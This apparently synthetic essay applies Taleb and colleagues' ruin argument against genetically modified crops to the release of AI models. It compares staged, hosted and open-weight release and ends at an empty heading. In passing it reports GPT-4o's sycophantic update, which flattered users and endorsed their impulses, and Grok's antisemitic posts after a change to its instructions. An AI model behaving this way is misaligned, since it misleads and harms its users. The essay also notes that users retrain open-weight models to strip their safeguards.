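# Releasing AI models to everyone at once: the ruin argument from genetically modified crops, and whether staged release answers it

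## Ruin, local harm and how AI models reach their users

The ruin argument is that we should refuse certain risks, however large the expected benefit, because nobody could recover from the worst outcome. It comes from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) used it against genetically modified crops in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. A similar worry applies to AI, since a developer can now release one model, faults included, to hundreds of millions of people within days. The 2014 paper does not discuss AI, so applying its argument to AI is an inference. Whether the inference holds depends on what counts as ruin and on how AI models reach their users.

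### Ruin and repeated exposure

Ruin is a loss from which a system cannot recover. The usual example is a gambler, who can recover from losing half his fortune but not from losing all of it, because he then has nothing left to bet. Taleb and colleagues give the extinction of a species as the biological equivalent. Mathematicians call such a point an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it ends there, however good its prospects were.

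A small risk of ruin can look reasonable to someone who takes it once. The trouble is that the same reasoning licenses taking it again. Suppose each exposure carries a probability p of ruin. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting ruin somewhere along the way is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in 10,000, a hundred exposures bring the total risk to about 1%, a thousand to about 9.5%, and ten thousand to about 63%. The risk at ten thousand exposures is below 100% because one disaster per ten thousand is only an average. Some runs of that length would contain two or three disasters, and others none. By 30,000 exposures the risk is about 95%, and it keeps rising. Taleb and colleagues, who also use one in ten thousand as their example, conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total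 ruin as if it were inevitable.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same at every exposure, that the exposures are independent of one another, and that nobody ever stops. Someone who takes the risk a hundred times and then quits faces a 1% chance of ruin, not certain ruin. Exposures may also be linked. If a food additive has a one in 10,000 chance of being deadly to everyone and is otherwise harmless to everyone, all the risk is in the first meal, and the next ten thousand add none. A risk that shrinks fast enough from one exposure to the next can also add up to far less than certainty. The formula therefore does not automatically apply to a developer that releases one AI model after another, because the fiftieth release need not carry the same risk as the first, and the two risks need not be independent.

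Taleb and colleagues' second argument does not depend on the risk being repeated. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by how long it lasts as well as how bad it is, and since ruin lasts forever, they count it as infinite harm. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can offset it. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every action, because almost every action has some conceivable path to catastrophe. They limit the argument in two ways. They treat some classes of risk as having practically zero probability, reasoning that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for about three billion years. They also apply the argument only to harm that can reach the whole system.

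### Local and systemic harm

Local harm stops at some boundary, so the rest of the system can carry on and learn from it. Systemic harm can reach the whole system, because it spreads through connections or strikes everywhere at once. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but as Taleb and colleagues point out, the mistake does not cause others to step into the road and may well make them more careful. They contrast this with the financial crash of 2008. Financial firms had come to depend on one another so heavily that a shock spread through all of them, and the stable figures since the 1980s had shown little sign that this could happen.

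The financial system survived the 2008 crisis, at great cost, so harm can be systemic without being ruin. Systemic harm has the reach needed to ruin the whole system, but calling it ruin requires a further argument that recovery would be impossible.

Risk analysts also distinguish thin tails from fat ones. Rare extremes dominate the total of a fat-tailed quantity, such as wealth, while no single observation matters much to the total of a thin-tailed one, such as human weight. Taleb's later technical book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), builds on this contrast. Taleb and colleagues argue that the total of separate local harms has thin tails and that interdependence produces fat ones. They reserve their strict precaution for cases that combine fat tails with systemic exposure.

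Writers on AI often use "systemic" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses "systemic risks" for those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, including labour market disruption. It notes that the European Union's AI Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Neither usage requires the harm to be irrecoverable.

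### The 2014 paper

Nassim Taleb, known for *The Black Swan* and then at New York University's engineering school, wrote the paper with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute. They wanted to restate the precautionary principle, which critics accuse of forbidding all progress. In the Rio Declaration's familiar version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Taleb and colleagues made the principle narrower in scope but much stricter where it applies. If an action carries a suspected risk of severe harm to the public as a whole, its proponents must first establish its safety with near-certainty. For lesser risks, ordinary risk management is enough. They think it is also enough for nuclear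 power in small amounts, because the dangers, though large, are well studied and stay local, but they would invoke the principle for nuclear power in large quantities. Taleb disclosed that an association of American nuclear operators had paid him for lecturing in 2011. The paper applies the principle to genetically modified crops because they cross with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two, and because growers plant the same crops over huge areas. In 2014 modified varieties made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans. Such crops also skip the slow local trials that, in the paper's view, kept the mistakes of traditional breeding from spreading.

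### From training to the user

A general-purpose AI model consists largely of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other material, then run it through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, they refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps explain why most people and companies use models trained by others.

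The unit that matters for the ruin argument is the model version, meaning one trained model with its settings. Every running copy of a version is identical, so all copies share the same dispositions, including any flaw that testing missed. Their answers can still differ, because people ask different things and a model may not always answer the same question the same way.

A model is also only one part of the product that people use. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several OpenAI models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. A developer can therefore change how a product behaves by retraining the model or, more quickly, by changing the software around it.

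Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and answers requests sent from an app or web page. Because the provider keeps the only working copies, it can change or withdraw the model for everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o model went through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 left it markedly sycophantic, prone to flatter users and to endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began releasing that update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's words. On Monday it started a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*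 states that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, and acknowledges that a single default cannot capture every preference among them.

Hosted models also reach people through other companies' products. A provider sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another, so a shop's customer-service chatbot may use a model the shop has never had on its own machines. Products that look unrelated can use the same few models. In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company began offering developers healthcare configurations, which pair some of its existing models with software for clinical questions.

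Changes that a provider makes centrally also reach users through this channel. OpenAI gives developers a label, "chat-latest", that always leads to the newest model in ChatGPT, and it pointed the label at a new version on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An application that calls the label gets the new model without any change to its own code. For serious use, OpenAI recommends calling a specific model by name, which gives some protection, but a named model can change too. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and advised developers who relied on images to rerun their tests. Providers also retire named models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records a notice of 2 June 2026 that gave developers six months before several older image models would be removed from the API.

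The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o release but not the gpt-oss-120b release. A hosting site can remove a model from its own pages, which is a significant barrier to casual misusers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copies stored or posted elsewhere still work. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it or see what people do with the copies they have. Casper and colleagues report that users have retrained thousands of open-weight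 text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Publishing the weights also has benefits, since outside researchers can study the model closely and others can adapt it to languages and tasks that its developer neglected.

Nobody in this literature compares the two kinds of release with the crop argument. A hosted model reaches everyone at once, as the 2014 paper warned about engineered crops, but its provider can withdraw it, while nobody can recall pollen. An open-weight model can't be recalled either, but its users adopt it at their own pace and may modify it, so the copies in use may come to differ. Neither spreads as traditional crop varieties did, from field to field and slowly enough for a bad one to die out where it was tried.

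Developers can slow a model's release by staging it. In a staged release, they make the model available in steps, for instance to a small group before the general public, and look for harm between steps. Does releasing a model to everyone at once remove the local testing that keeps mistakes survivable, and does staged release restore it?

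## Why the crop argument prefers slow local testing

Taleb and colleagues argue that mistakes in nature and traditional farming stay survivable because of the way new plants spread. New plants often fail, and some are poisonous, but each starts as a tiny share of the population, runs into barriers, and tends to die out where it does harm. They call this bottom-up tinkering. Change comes through many small, separate trials, and a new plant spreads only if it survives where someone tried it. They contrast this with top-down engineering, in which designers plan a change to achieve a particular effect and introduce it without those local trials. An engineered crop can then cover much of a country's farmland before anyone has seen how it behaves there.

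### The case for starting small

A mutation begins in one organism and has to compete for many generations before it makes up a noticeable part of the population. Most mutations never get that far. Genes sometimes cross between species in nature too, as defenders of engineered crops often point out. Taleb and colleagues reply that the transfers we can still find are the few that survived long selection, and that none spread to a large fraction of a species at once.

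Geography then limits how far a variant can spread. Oceans, deserts, mountains and differences in climate keep harm from spreading everywhere, and even the largest forest fires stop somewhere. These barriers sometimes fail. Ash and gas from a meteor strike can cross the world through the atmosphere, and human transport now carries species and diseases across barriers that used to stop them.

Within the barriers, a cause of harm tends to eliminate itself. A germ that kills its host quickly has fewer chances to infect another, so selection works against extreme lethality. This protection depends on a shared history between germ and host, which is why diseases that jump from animals to people, such as HIV and bird flu, can be so dangerous. Farmers filtered food plants in a similar way, keeping the ones people could eat over many generations. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *Response to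 review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle*, note that tomatoes and potatoes belong to the often toxic nightshade family and that many wild potatoes still poison people.

All this takes time. Taleb and colleagues cite work in theoretical biology on "error thresholds" to support the claim that selection can keep up with only a limited rate of new variation. Above that rate, harmful mutations appear faster than selection removes them.

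The damage from a hidden fault also depends on how fast the variety spreads. Suppose a new variety starts on one field in 10,000 and has a fault that takes five seasons to show. If its area doubles every season, it will occupy 32 fields in 10,000 when the fault appears, and growers can lose at most about 0.3% of the crop. If its area grows tenfold every season, it will fill all 10,000 fields after four seasons, one season before the fault appears.

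Taleb and colleagues doubt that developers could solve the problem by testing seed harder before selling it, because engineers plan for the conditions they expect and a complex environment produces others. Their example is an attempt to modernise air traffic control that cost $3–6 billion. Its managers abandoned it without changing any part of the system, because nobody could evaluate the risks of switching over. Taleb and colleagues also list medical treatments whose harms emerged only after wide use. Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol to reduce miscarriages, but it caused cancers a generation later in daughters exposed in the womb. Taleb and colleagues write that everything on the list had passed best-practice testing. That is hard to believe of two of the items, lobotomy and "obsessive hygiene", but the drug examples support the argument without them.

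Taleb and colleagues count the Internet, Wikipedia and iPhone app communities among the successful evolved systems, so they are not favoring the natural over the artificial. Each of the three has a platform and rules that let many contributors make small changes and try them in real use. A bad edit to Wikipedia spoils one article, and a bad app affects only the people who installed it. The praise fits these changes better than the platforms themselves. A fault in the phone's operating system could reach every app at once, and they don't discuss that case. Still, they clearly don't treat software as inherently dangerous.

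### One large stone and many pebbles

Why prefer many small failures to one large one, if the total damage is the same? The answer is that the total is usually not the same. Taleb and colleagues compare being hit by a big stone with being pelted by pebbles of the same total weight. The stone does far more harm. If H(x) is the harm from a shock of size x, then for anything fragile, up to the point where it breaks,

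H(X) > k × H(X/k)

where k is the number of equal pieces into which we divide the shock. If harm grows with the square of the weight, for instance, one stone of weight 10 does 100 units of harm and ten pebbles of weight 1 do 10 units between them.

According to the crop argument, one large shock does more harm to almost anything fragile than many small shocks of the same total size, because anything that accumulated damage from small shocks would already have broken. The example given is a coffee cup on a table. Instruments record millions of earthquakes a year, and a cup damaged slightly by each would not last long. Small earthquakes leave the cup intact, but a single large one destroys it. The rule is too broad as stated, since tyres wear away gradually and lead builds up in the body. But a food supply does resemble the cup. If one variety fails on a tenth of the land, the other nine tenths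 can supply food and next year's seed. If it fails on nine tenths, the harm is much more than nine times as great, because so little land remains to supply food or seed.

The same curve makes small trials less informative than they look. A substance can be harmless at one dose and disastrous at a higher one, and Taleb and colleagues themselves warn about pollutants that people consider safe because they have only seen small doses. Their advice is to divide exposure among many unrelated sources, as an investor might put equal sums into many funds so that no single failure ruins them. This works well only if the funds don't all lose value at the same time.

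### The potato fallacy

Defenders of engineered crops point out that, from the sixteenth century, people brought potatoes, tomatoes and other plants from the Americas to the Old World quite abruptly, and no environmental disaster followed. Taleb and colleagues call this argument the potato fallacy. They answer that farmers in the Americas had developed these plants slowly, in the surroundings where they grew, and that a plant which damaged those surroundings would not have kept spreading. They add that past luck proves little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the gun is safe.

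The point about luck is sound. If n independent introductions have all gone well, we still cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a risk of about 3/n for each. After a thousand harmless introductions, the risk of disaster from each could still be about 0.3%. But this counts against new conventional varieties as much as against engineered ones.

Their point about slow development is weaker, because the potato was taken from the Andes to Europe. In their response to Charles, Taleb and colleagues explain that invasive species are dangerous because transport takes them out of the setting in which they evolved. They allow that a species should not devastate ecosystems sufficiently like its own, so a long local history is good evidence only about similar places. Even in similar places, a plant can pass every local trial and fail later for a different reason. In the nineteenth-century potato famine,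 centuries of selection in the Andes did not protect people who had come to depend on a few closely related potatoes. Taleb and colleagues use the famine to illustrate how monoculture, the growing of a single crop over a large area, increases the risk of ruin.

### How a crop is made and how it spreads

Taleb and colleagues trace the danger of engineered crops to the combination of targeted genetic engineering and monoculture. Charles, a biologist who reviewed their paper, objected that they had conflated the two, since farmers practise monoculture without any engineering. Taleb and colleagues replied that they had listed them as distinct factors, but agreed that monoculture of conventionally bred crops is a systemic concern and said that farming should become more diverse.

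Whether a crop is genetically engineered doesn't determine how widely it is planted. Someone could engineer a plant and grow it in a single valley, while a conventional breeder could sell one trait to a whole continent. American breeders had spread a single trait widely by 1970, when a fungus attacked most of the country's corn.

To make hybrid corn seed, growers cross two parent lines, and they have to stop the mother plants from fertilising themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which produce the pollen. In the 1940s breeders found corn that couldn't produce working pollen because of its unusual cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. This "Texas" cytoplasm made removing the tassels unnecessary. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*, a genetic comparison of the fungi involved,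 includes a short history of the trait. Breeders put it into more and more of their best lines through the 1960s, and by 1970, 85–90% of American corn had it, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*. They did this by ordinary breeding, before anyone could splice genes.

Southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease in the United States until a new strain of the fungus appeared. The strain, race T, was especially damaging to corn with Texas cytoplasm. In 1969, farmers noticed the problem in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa. The next year the disease spread through Florida, Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi between late February and June, and the wind carried its spores north. By late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

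Bauer puts the 1970 corn harvest about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15%, below an original forecast of 4.8 billion. Drought caused part of that shortfall. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* estimates the loss at about 16%, worth some $8 billion in current terms. Shike writes in *When the Corn Died* that the disease ravaged an estimated 25% of the crop, but this may be the share of corn it damaged rather than the share of grain farmers lost.

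Almost all the corn shared a flaw that made it vulnerable to the blight, but the blight also needed warm, damp weather, so much of the crop survived. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog, 2012) maps how each county's harvest compared with its expected yield. Yields fell far short in the southeast and suffered in the southern part of the Corn Belt, but held steady or rose in the north and west. Nobody had planned this protection, and a warmer, wetter summer further north could have removed it.

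The corn failed because the plants shared one trait, not because they were alike in general. The University of Wisconsin's *History No. 2 Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn csm T Visual* (2025) gives a first-hand account of a field experiment on a different leaf disease, done before the epidemic. The writer and a colleague, Deane Arny, planted two lines of corn that were genetically identical except that one had Texas cytoplasm. That line was susceptible and the other was resistant. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) makes the general point that the risk of crop failure grows with the uniformity of the trait that makes plants susceptible and with the area planted. Plants that differ in most other ways can still fail together if they share that trait.

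So spread can produce a systemic failure without engineering, though one case cannot show that engineering adds nothing to the risk. In answering Charles, Taleb and colleagues cite a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences that ranks breeding methods by their likelihood of unintended effects. Three of the four riskiest methods are forms of genetic engineering. But the riskiest is mutation breeding, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, and one way of inserting genes from a close relative ranks as safer than an ordinary cross between related species. Taleb and colleagues respond that the ranking concerns genetic effects and that ecological effects might rank differently. That may be true, but the report's ranking does not cleanly separate engineering from breeding.

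The epidemic is also a problem for slow testing. Farmers had grown corn with Texas cytoplasm widely since the early 1960s, and it did well because the fungus that could exploit it was not yet in their fields. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the mutated fungus to 1961, in the Philippines. Taleb and colleagues write that local failure serves as information for improvement. In this case the failure was local and the information was available for nearly a decade, yet American seed companies kept expanding their use of the trait. Farmers in the Corn Belt saw the damage in 1969, with only one winter left before planting.

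The perspective article *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* defends the breeders against the common charge that they blundered, arguing that they were making a useful improvement and had unusually bad luck. If so, careful people acting in good faith can still spread a hidden fault across most of a country, which is roughly what Taleb and colleagues fear.

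### Why corn recovered

The epidemic lasted essentially one year, and the 1971 harvest set a record for yield. Bauer gives most of the credit to the weather rather than to resistant seed. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August held the fungus back. The disease was still widespread in late August 1971, when about 55% of the Corn Belt's corn acreage had slight or mild infection and a little under 20% had moderate or severe infection.

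Seed was the second factor. Outside the deep South, growers planted 5–20% more corn with normal cytoplasm than expected, much of it in areas that the blight had hit hard in 1970. The full switch to normal cytoplasm took longer. Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, says that researchers had identified the cause and a potential remedy by late summer 1970. The remedy was in place two years later, after one cycle of seed production, and the average yield was 10% higher than ever before.

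Breeders could switch away from Texas cytoplasm because they still had lines with normal cytoplasm, and growers could go back to removing tassels by hand. Breeders also had many other varieties to draw on. For *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, Duvick surveyed the leaders of 125 American breeding programmes in 1981 and received 101 replies. He counted 454 maize hybrids in commercial use in 1980 and another 7,642 in advanced trials. These figures come from a decade after the epidemic, when breeders had extra reason to keep alternatives, and Duvick worked for a seed company, Pioneer Hi-Bred. Even so, they show that breeders can have many alternatives available when the crop in the field looks uniform.

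A reserve helps only if it differs in the right respect. Duvick found that when a mildew that attacks sorghum spread to maize in Texas, several ordinary Corn Belt lines resisted it, while lines from a range of Caribbean and Central American sources had no resistance. The National Research Council notes that a foreign fungus virtually destroyed the American chestnut even though the species was genetically varied, but it considers such cases unusual. It also warns that many poorer countries lack the breeding programmes that would supply a replacement. The corn epidemic was systemic but fell short of ruin because of the weather, the unaffected farms and the seed that breeders had kept. With nothing in reserve, the same flaw could have done lasting damage.

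### Is there a real line between bottom-up and top-down?

Several critics reject the distinction between bred and engineered crops, on which the argument rests. Charles argued that crops have never been subject to natural selection, because people do the selecting, and that genetic engineering should be compared with modern breeding programmes rather than ancestral farming. Taleb and colleagues replied that they have no objection to human involvement, and that what matters is whether small changes have been tested extensively in the real world. They define engineered organisms by targeted changes to genes, whereas breeders change genes indirectly by choosing traits.

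If a history of gradual testing makes a variety safe, as this reply holds, then an engineered plant that began on a few farms and spread over decades would acquire that history too. Taleb and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and they would probably add that a fish gene in a tomato is a bigger jump than any breeder could make. An article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Logic for using precautionary principle with GMOs faulty* (2015) disputes this on the grounds that selective breeding reshuffles thousands of genes at random. The article measures the jump by how much DNA moves, while Taleb and colleagues measure it by how much the plant's workings change.

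Giovanni Tagliabue, an Italian philosopher of the life sciences, thinks there is no such category as "GMO". In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category*, he compares two potatoes that both lack a certain type of starch. Breeders made one by inserting DNA and the other by inducing mutations, and he asks why we should fear only the first. He also mentions the Lenape potato, a highly toxic variety that came from traditional breeding, and concludes that regulators should assess each new plant case by case, regardless of method. Taleb and colleagues' answer to Charles, that they sort methods by process and degree of uncertainty rather than by biological mechanism, applies here too. But it doesn't explain why the two potatoes should be treated differently, because mutation breeding also skips the slow history of local testing.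 Case-by-case assessment can also miss threats that haven't arrived yet. An assessor who examined Texas cytoplasm carefully in 1965 would have had no race T in American fields to test it against.

Nathanael Johnson, writing in Grist, disputes the claim that bottom-up change is safe. About 2.5 billion years ago, microbes evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which was then a poison, and a mass extinction followed. A new microbe may also have caused the extinction at the end of the Permian period, which killed about 90% of species. Taleb and colleagues partly answer this objection in their 2014 paper. They accept that mass extinctions happen, at intervals of millions of years, and say that nobody knows how far outside events such as meteor strikes drive them. They claim that nature rarely ruins itself, and Johnson's examples are compatible with that.

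The oxygen case raises a more serious problem, however, because local selection removes a variant that harms itself or its immediate surroundings, but not one that thrives where it is while its harm builds up everywhere else. Johnson also argues that the worry about rapid global distribution is an argument for diversity and against bigness, and that banning engineered crops would still leave top-down seeds spread across the world. He is right about that on the evidence of 1970, and Taleb and colleagues partly agree in their own remarks on monoculture.

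Steven Novella, a neurologist, accepts the falling-stone argument's premise that a hundred falls from one foot do not equal one fall from a hundred feet. But in The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a response to an earlier draft, he argues that engineered crops are like the small falls, because ecosystems recover even from invasive species, which he considers far riskier, by settling into a new equilibrium. Taleb and colleagues' treatment of scale implies, in reply, that the size of the fall depends on how much of the system is exposed together. Putting one trait in nearly all the corn would then be a single larger fall, whoever bred it, while growing a hundred unrelated crops on scattered farms would be a hundred small ones.

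In *Taleb on GMOs*, the economist Jayson Lusk doubts that engineered crops are top-down, because farmers have to be willing to buy the seed. But farmers also chose Texas cytoplasm hybrids freely, and millions of separate decisions produced one dominant trait. The National Research Council observes that farmers generally do not worry about this kind of vulnerability until it affects production. The Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia objects that no crop variety can grow everywhere, because each must suit the local climate, soil and day length. That is a good objection to the fear of one plant covering the earth, but a single trait can spread much further than any single variety, since breeders can put it into many hybrids, as they did with Texas cytoplasm.

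The objections weaken Taleb and colleagues' argument about how people make crops, but their argument about how crops spread remains fairly strong. A trait is dangerous when it reaches most of a system before its faults appear, and genetic engineering matters mainly when it helps that happen.

### What makes a test local

The remedy Taleb and colleagues prefer fits this narrower reading. Where harm can spread, they recommend barriers that stop shocks from travelling, so that people can keep experimenting and suffer only local harm. Where nobody can build such barriers, they want a rigorous evaluation of possible global harm before anyone acts. They would rather reduce the dependence that lets harm spread than add new interventions, which may create risks of their own. On a farm this could mean rotating crops and breaking up large adjoining areas of the same variety, both of which would address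 problems that the National Research Council describes.

The events of 1970 and the argument of Taleb and colleagues, who give no checklist themselves, imply four conditions for a local test. The conditions apply to field trials of engineered crops and, by inference, to the early stages of an AI release.

1. The new thing must hold a small share of the system while its faults are unknown, so that the rest can make up for its failure. Texas cytoplasm met this condition in its early years and had long since ceased to by 1970.

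2. Something must separate the trial from everything else. Distance or climate may do it, provided that the harm cannot cross. A new strain of a soil fungus can stay in one field for decades, whereas the spores of race T travelled on the wind from the Gulf states to Canada in a single season.

3. The trial must run for longer than the harm takes to appear, and the new thing must not multiply much in the meantime. This is the hardest condition to verify, because nobody knows in advance how long an unknown harm will take. With Texas cytoplasm the harm depended on a later change in the fungus, so no fixed trial period could have guaranteed its discovery.

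4. The failure must stay where it happens and end there. A food plant that poisons the people who grow it soon loses its growers. A gene that has already crossed into wild plants remains after the farmer has ploughed up the crop.

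## How quickly one AI model reaches everyone

Applied to AI, the ruin argument has four premises:

1. A new model version reaches a large share of people before its faults can show locally.
2. Its copies are alike, so its faults appear in many places together.
3. Faults that appear together can grow into ruin.
4. Nothing stops or reverses them in time.

The reason Taleb and colleagues give for refusing engineered crops also applies to an AI release if all four are true of it, but not if even one is false. For instance, identical copies do little damage if someone finds their shared fault while only a few hundred people are using them.

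The four-premise argument is an inference from the 2014 paper, though other writers have come close to making it. *Humanity must adopt AI safeguards before it's too late*, a 2026 opinion article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, lists both genetic engineering and AI as activities whose proponents should bear the burden of proof. It applies the precautionary principle in its general form and makes no claim about how either one spreads. *Dealing with the rational fear about GMOs and global catastrophe*, Johnson's reply to the crop paper in Grist, gives AI that evolves, copies itself and takes over the world as an example of a catastrophe that warrants precaution. The four-premise argument instead concerns AI that a company spreads.

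*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) comes closest. In it, two legal scholars and a mathematician argue that a small defect in a widely used model can spread to every setting that depends on it. They also warn that by the time a model's effects are properly understood, it may be too late to act. They compare this to pandemic lockdowns, which work best when imposed early, before the facts are known. This gives some support to premises 2 and 4.

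Premise 1 is a claim about how fast AI spreads, which depends on what is spreading. An AI product gains users over years, and organisations take even longer to rearrange their work around it. But once people are using the product, its provider can replace the model inside it within days.

### How fast the product gains users

American farmers decided each year whether engineered seed suited their fields, and they took up some crops very quickly. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans, which survive weedkillers that would kill ordinary soybeans, went from 7% of the country's soybean acres in 1996, their first commercial year, to 68% in 2001, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in *Genetically engineered soybean, cotton, and corn seeds have become widely adopted*. USDA's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* puts the share at 96% in 2025. Corn that produces its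 own insecticide spread more slowly, from about 8% of corn acres in 1997 to 19% in 2000 and 87% in 2025. USDA suggests that this growth may be partly due to new varieties that resist more pests, and that the share may rise and fall with the severity of infestations.

Engineered crops covered 1.7 million hectares worldwide in 1996 and 191.7 million in 2018, according to ISAAA (2020), an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026) reports that the consultancy AgbioInvestor counted a record 216 million in 2025. *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant*, by Inf'OGM, a group critical of the crops, puts their 2024 share of the world's farmland at only 4.2%, which must include pasture. It adds that for decades the crops have hardly spread beyond a few countries and four plant species.

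ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, compiles the weekly user numbers OpenAI has announced since then. The latest is more than 1.2 billion, from a press briefing on 2 December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The table compares these numbers with ISAAA's figures for the same stage in the spread of engineered crops.

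| Time since launch | Engineered crops, world area | ChatGPT, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | 11.0 million hectares (1997) | 100 million (November 2023) |
| About 2 years | 27.8 million hectares (1998) | 300 million (December 2024) |
| About 3 years | 39.9 million hectares (1999) | 800 million (October 2025) |
| About 4 years | 44.2 million hectares (2000) | more than 1.2 billion (December 2026) |

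Between the first year and the fourth, the area planted with the crops grew fourfold and ChatGPT's weekly users grew twelvefold. The comparison is rough because it sets land area against numbers of people. The ChatGPT figures also come from OpenAI itself, and a person who asks one question a week counts the same as one who uses ChatGPT all day.

Even so, 1.2 billion people is about one in seven of the world's population. After four years, ChatGPT has reached a much smaller share of humanity than the share of American soybean land that herbicide-tolerant soybeans, the fastest-spreading engineered crop, held after five. Four years of growing use also leave time for many faults to show, so ChatGPT's growth alone gives premise 1 only modest support.

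### How fast a provider replaces the model

A provider can change the model for all of a product's existing users in days. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and OpenAI switched them to the new model within days. At first it also removed older models from ChatGPT's menu, but it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after complaints. Most ChatGPT users could not stay on an older model while others tried the new one, whereas a farmer who distrusted engineered soybeans in 1996 could plant the old seed and watch a neighbour's field.

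A columnist in The Irish Times described the 700 million as part of an ongoing live test. The columnist would have accepted the early mistakes, which included errors in spelling and geography, if the test had been partly enclosed, but schools, businesses and public services were already using the product. This objection closely resembles the crop argument's objection to engineered seed, although the column is about regulation and never mentions crops. The mistakes it describes were minor and easy to spot. They are evidence that faults get through a developer's own testing, but not of how serious such faults can be.

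How many people a fault reaches depends on two lengths of time. Suppose a provider moves its users to a new version at an even pace over R days, and a fault takes D days to show after the first users get it. The share of users who already have the version when the fault shows is

D / R

up to a maximum of 100%. If the switch takes five days, a fault that shows after one day has reached 20% of users, and a fault that takes a week has reached everyone. With herbicide-tolerant soybeans, a fault that showed in the first season would have appeared on 7% of American soybean acres. Only a fault that stayed hidden until the sixth season would have reached 68%. So the crops could outrun faults that took several years to appear, while a hosted model can outrun faults that take a week.

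A provider can change a model's behaviour even faster by changing its instructions, which requires no training. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. That month, xAI blamed an update to the instructions that Grok received along with people's posts. The new lines included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. These few sentences changed how Grok behaved towards everyone who addressed it on X. xAI said that the underlying model had not changed and that the faulty update was live for about 16 hours.

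Developers also update their models often. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, a policy organisation, examined 143 updates that five developers made between October 2023 and January 2025, or almost two a month for each developer. It judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, in the European Union's sense of the term, and that 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. The 61.1% covers new features and wider availability as well as new abilities, so an update can count without making the model itself any more dangerous. The frequency of updates matters more for premise 1, because each update reaches people and businesses that already depend on the model.

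An update to ChatGPT's default model changes the answers that hundreds of millions of people get. A developer may consider the update minor because little in the model has changed, but under the crop argument its size depends on how many people it reaches before anyone has tried it. Frequent updates can therefore resemble the small, well-tested changes that Taleb and colleagues praise in software without being small in this sense.

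### How fast organisations rearrange their work

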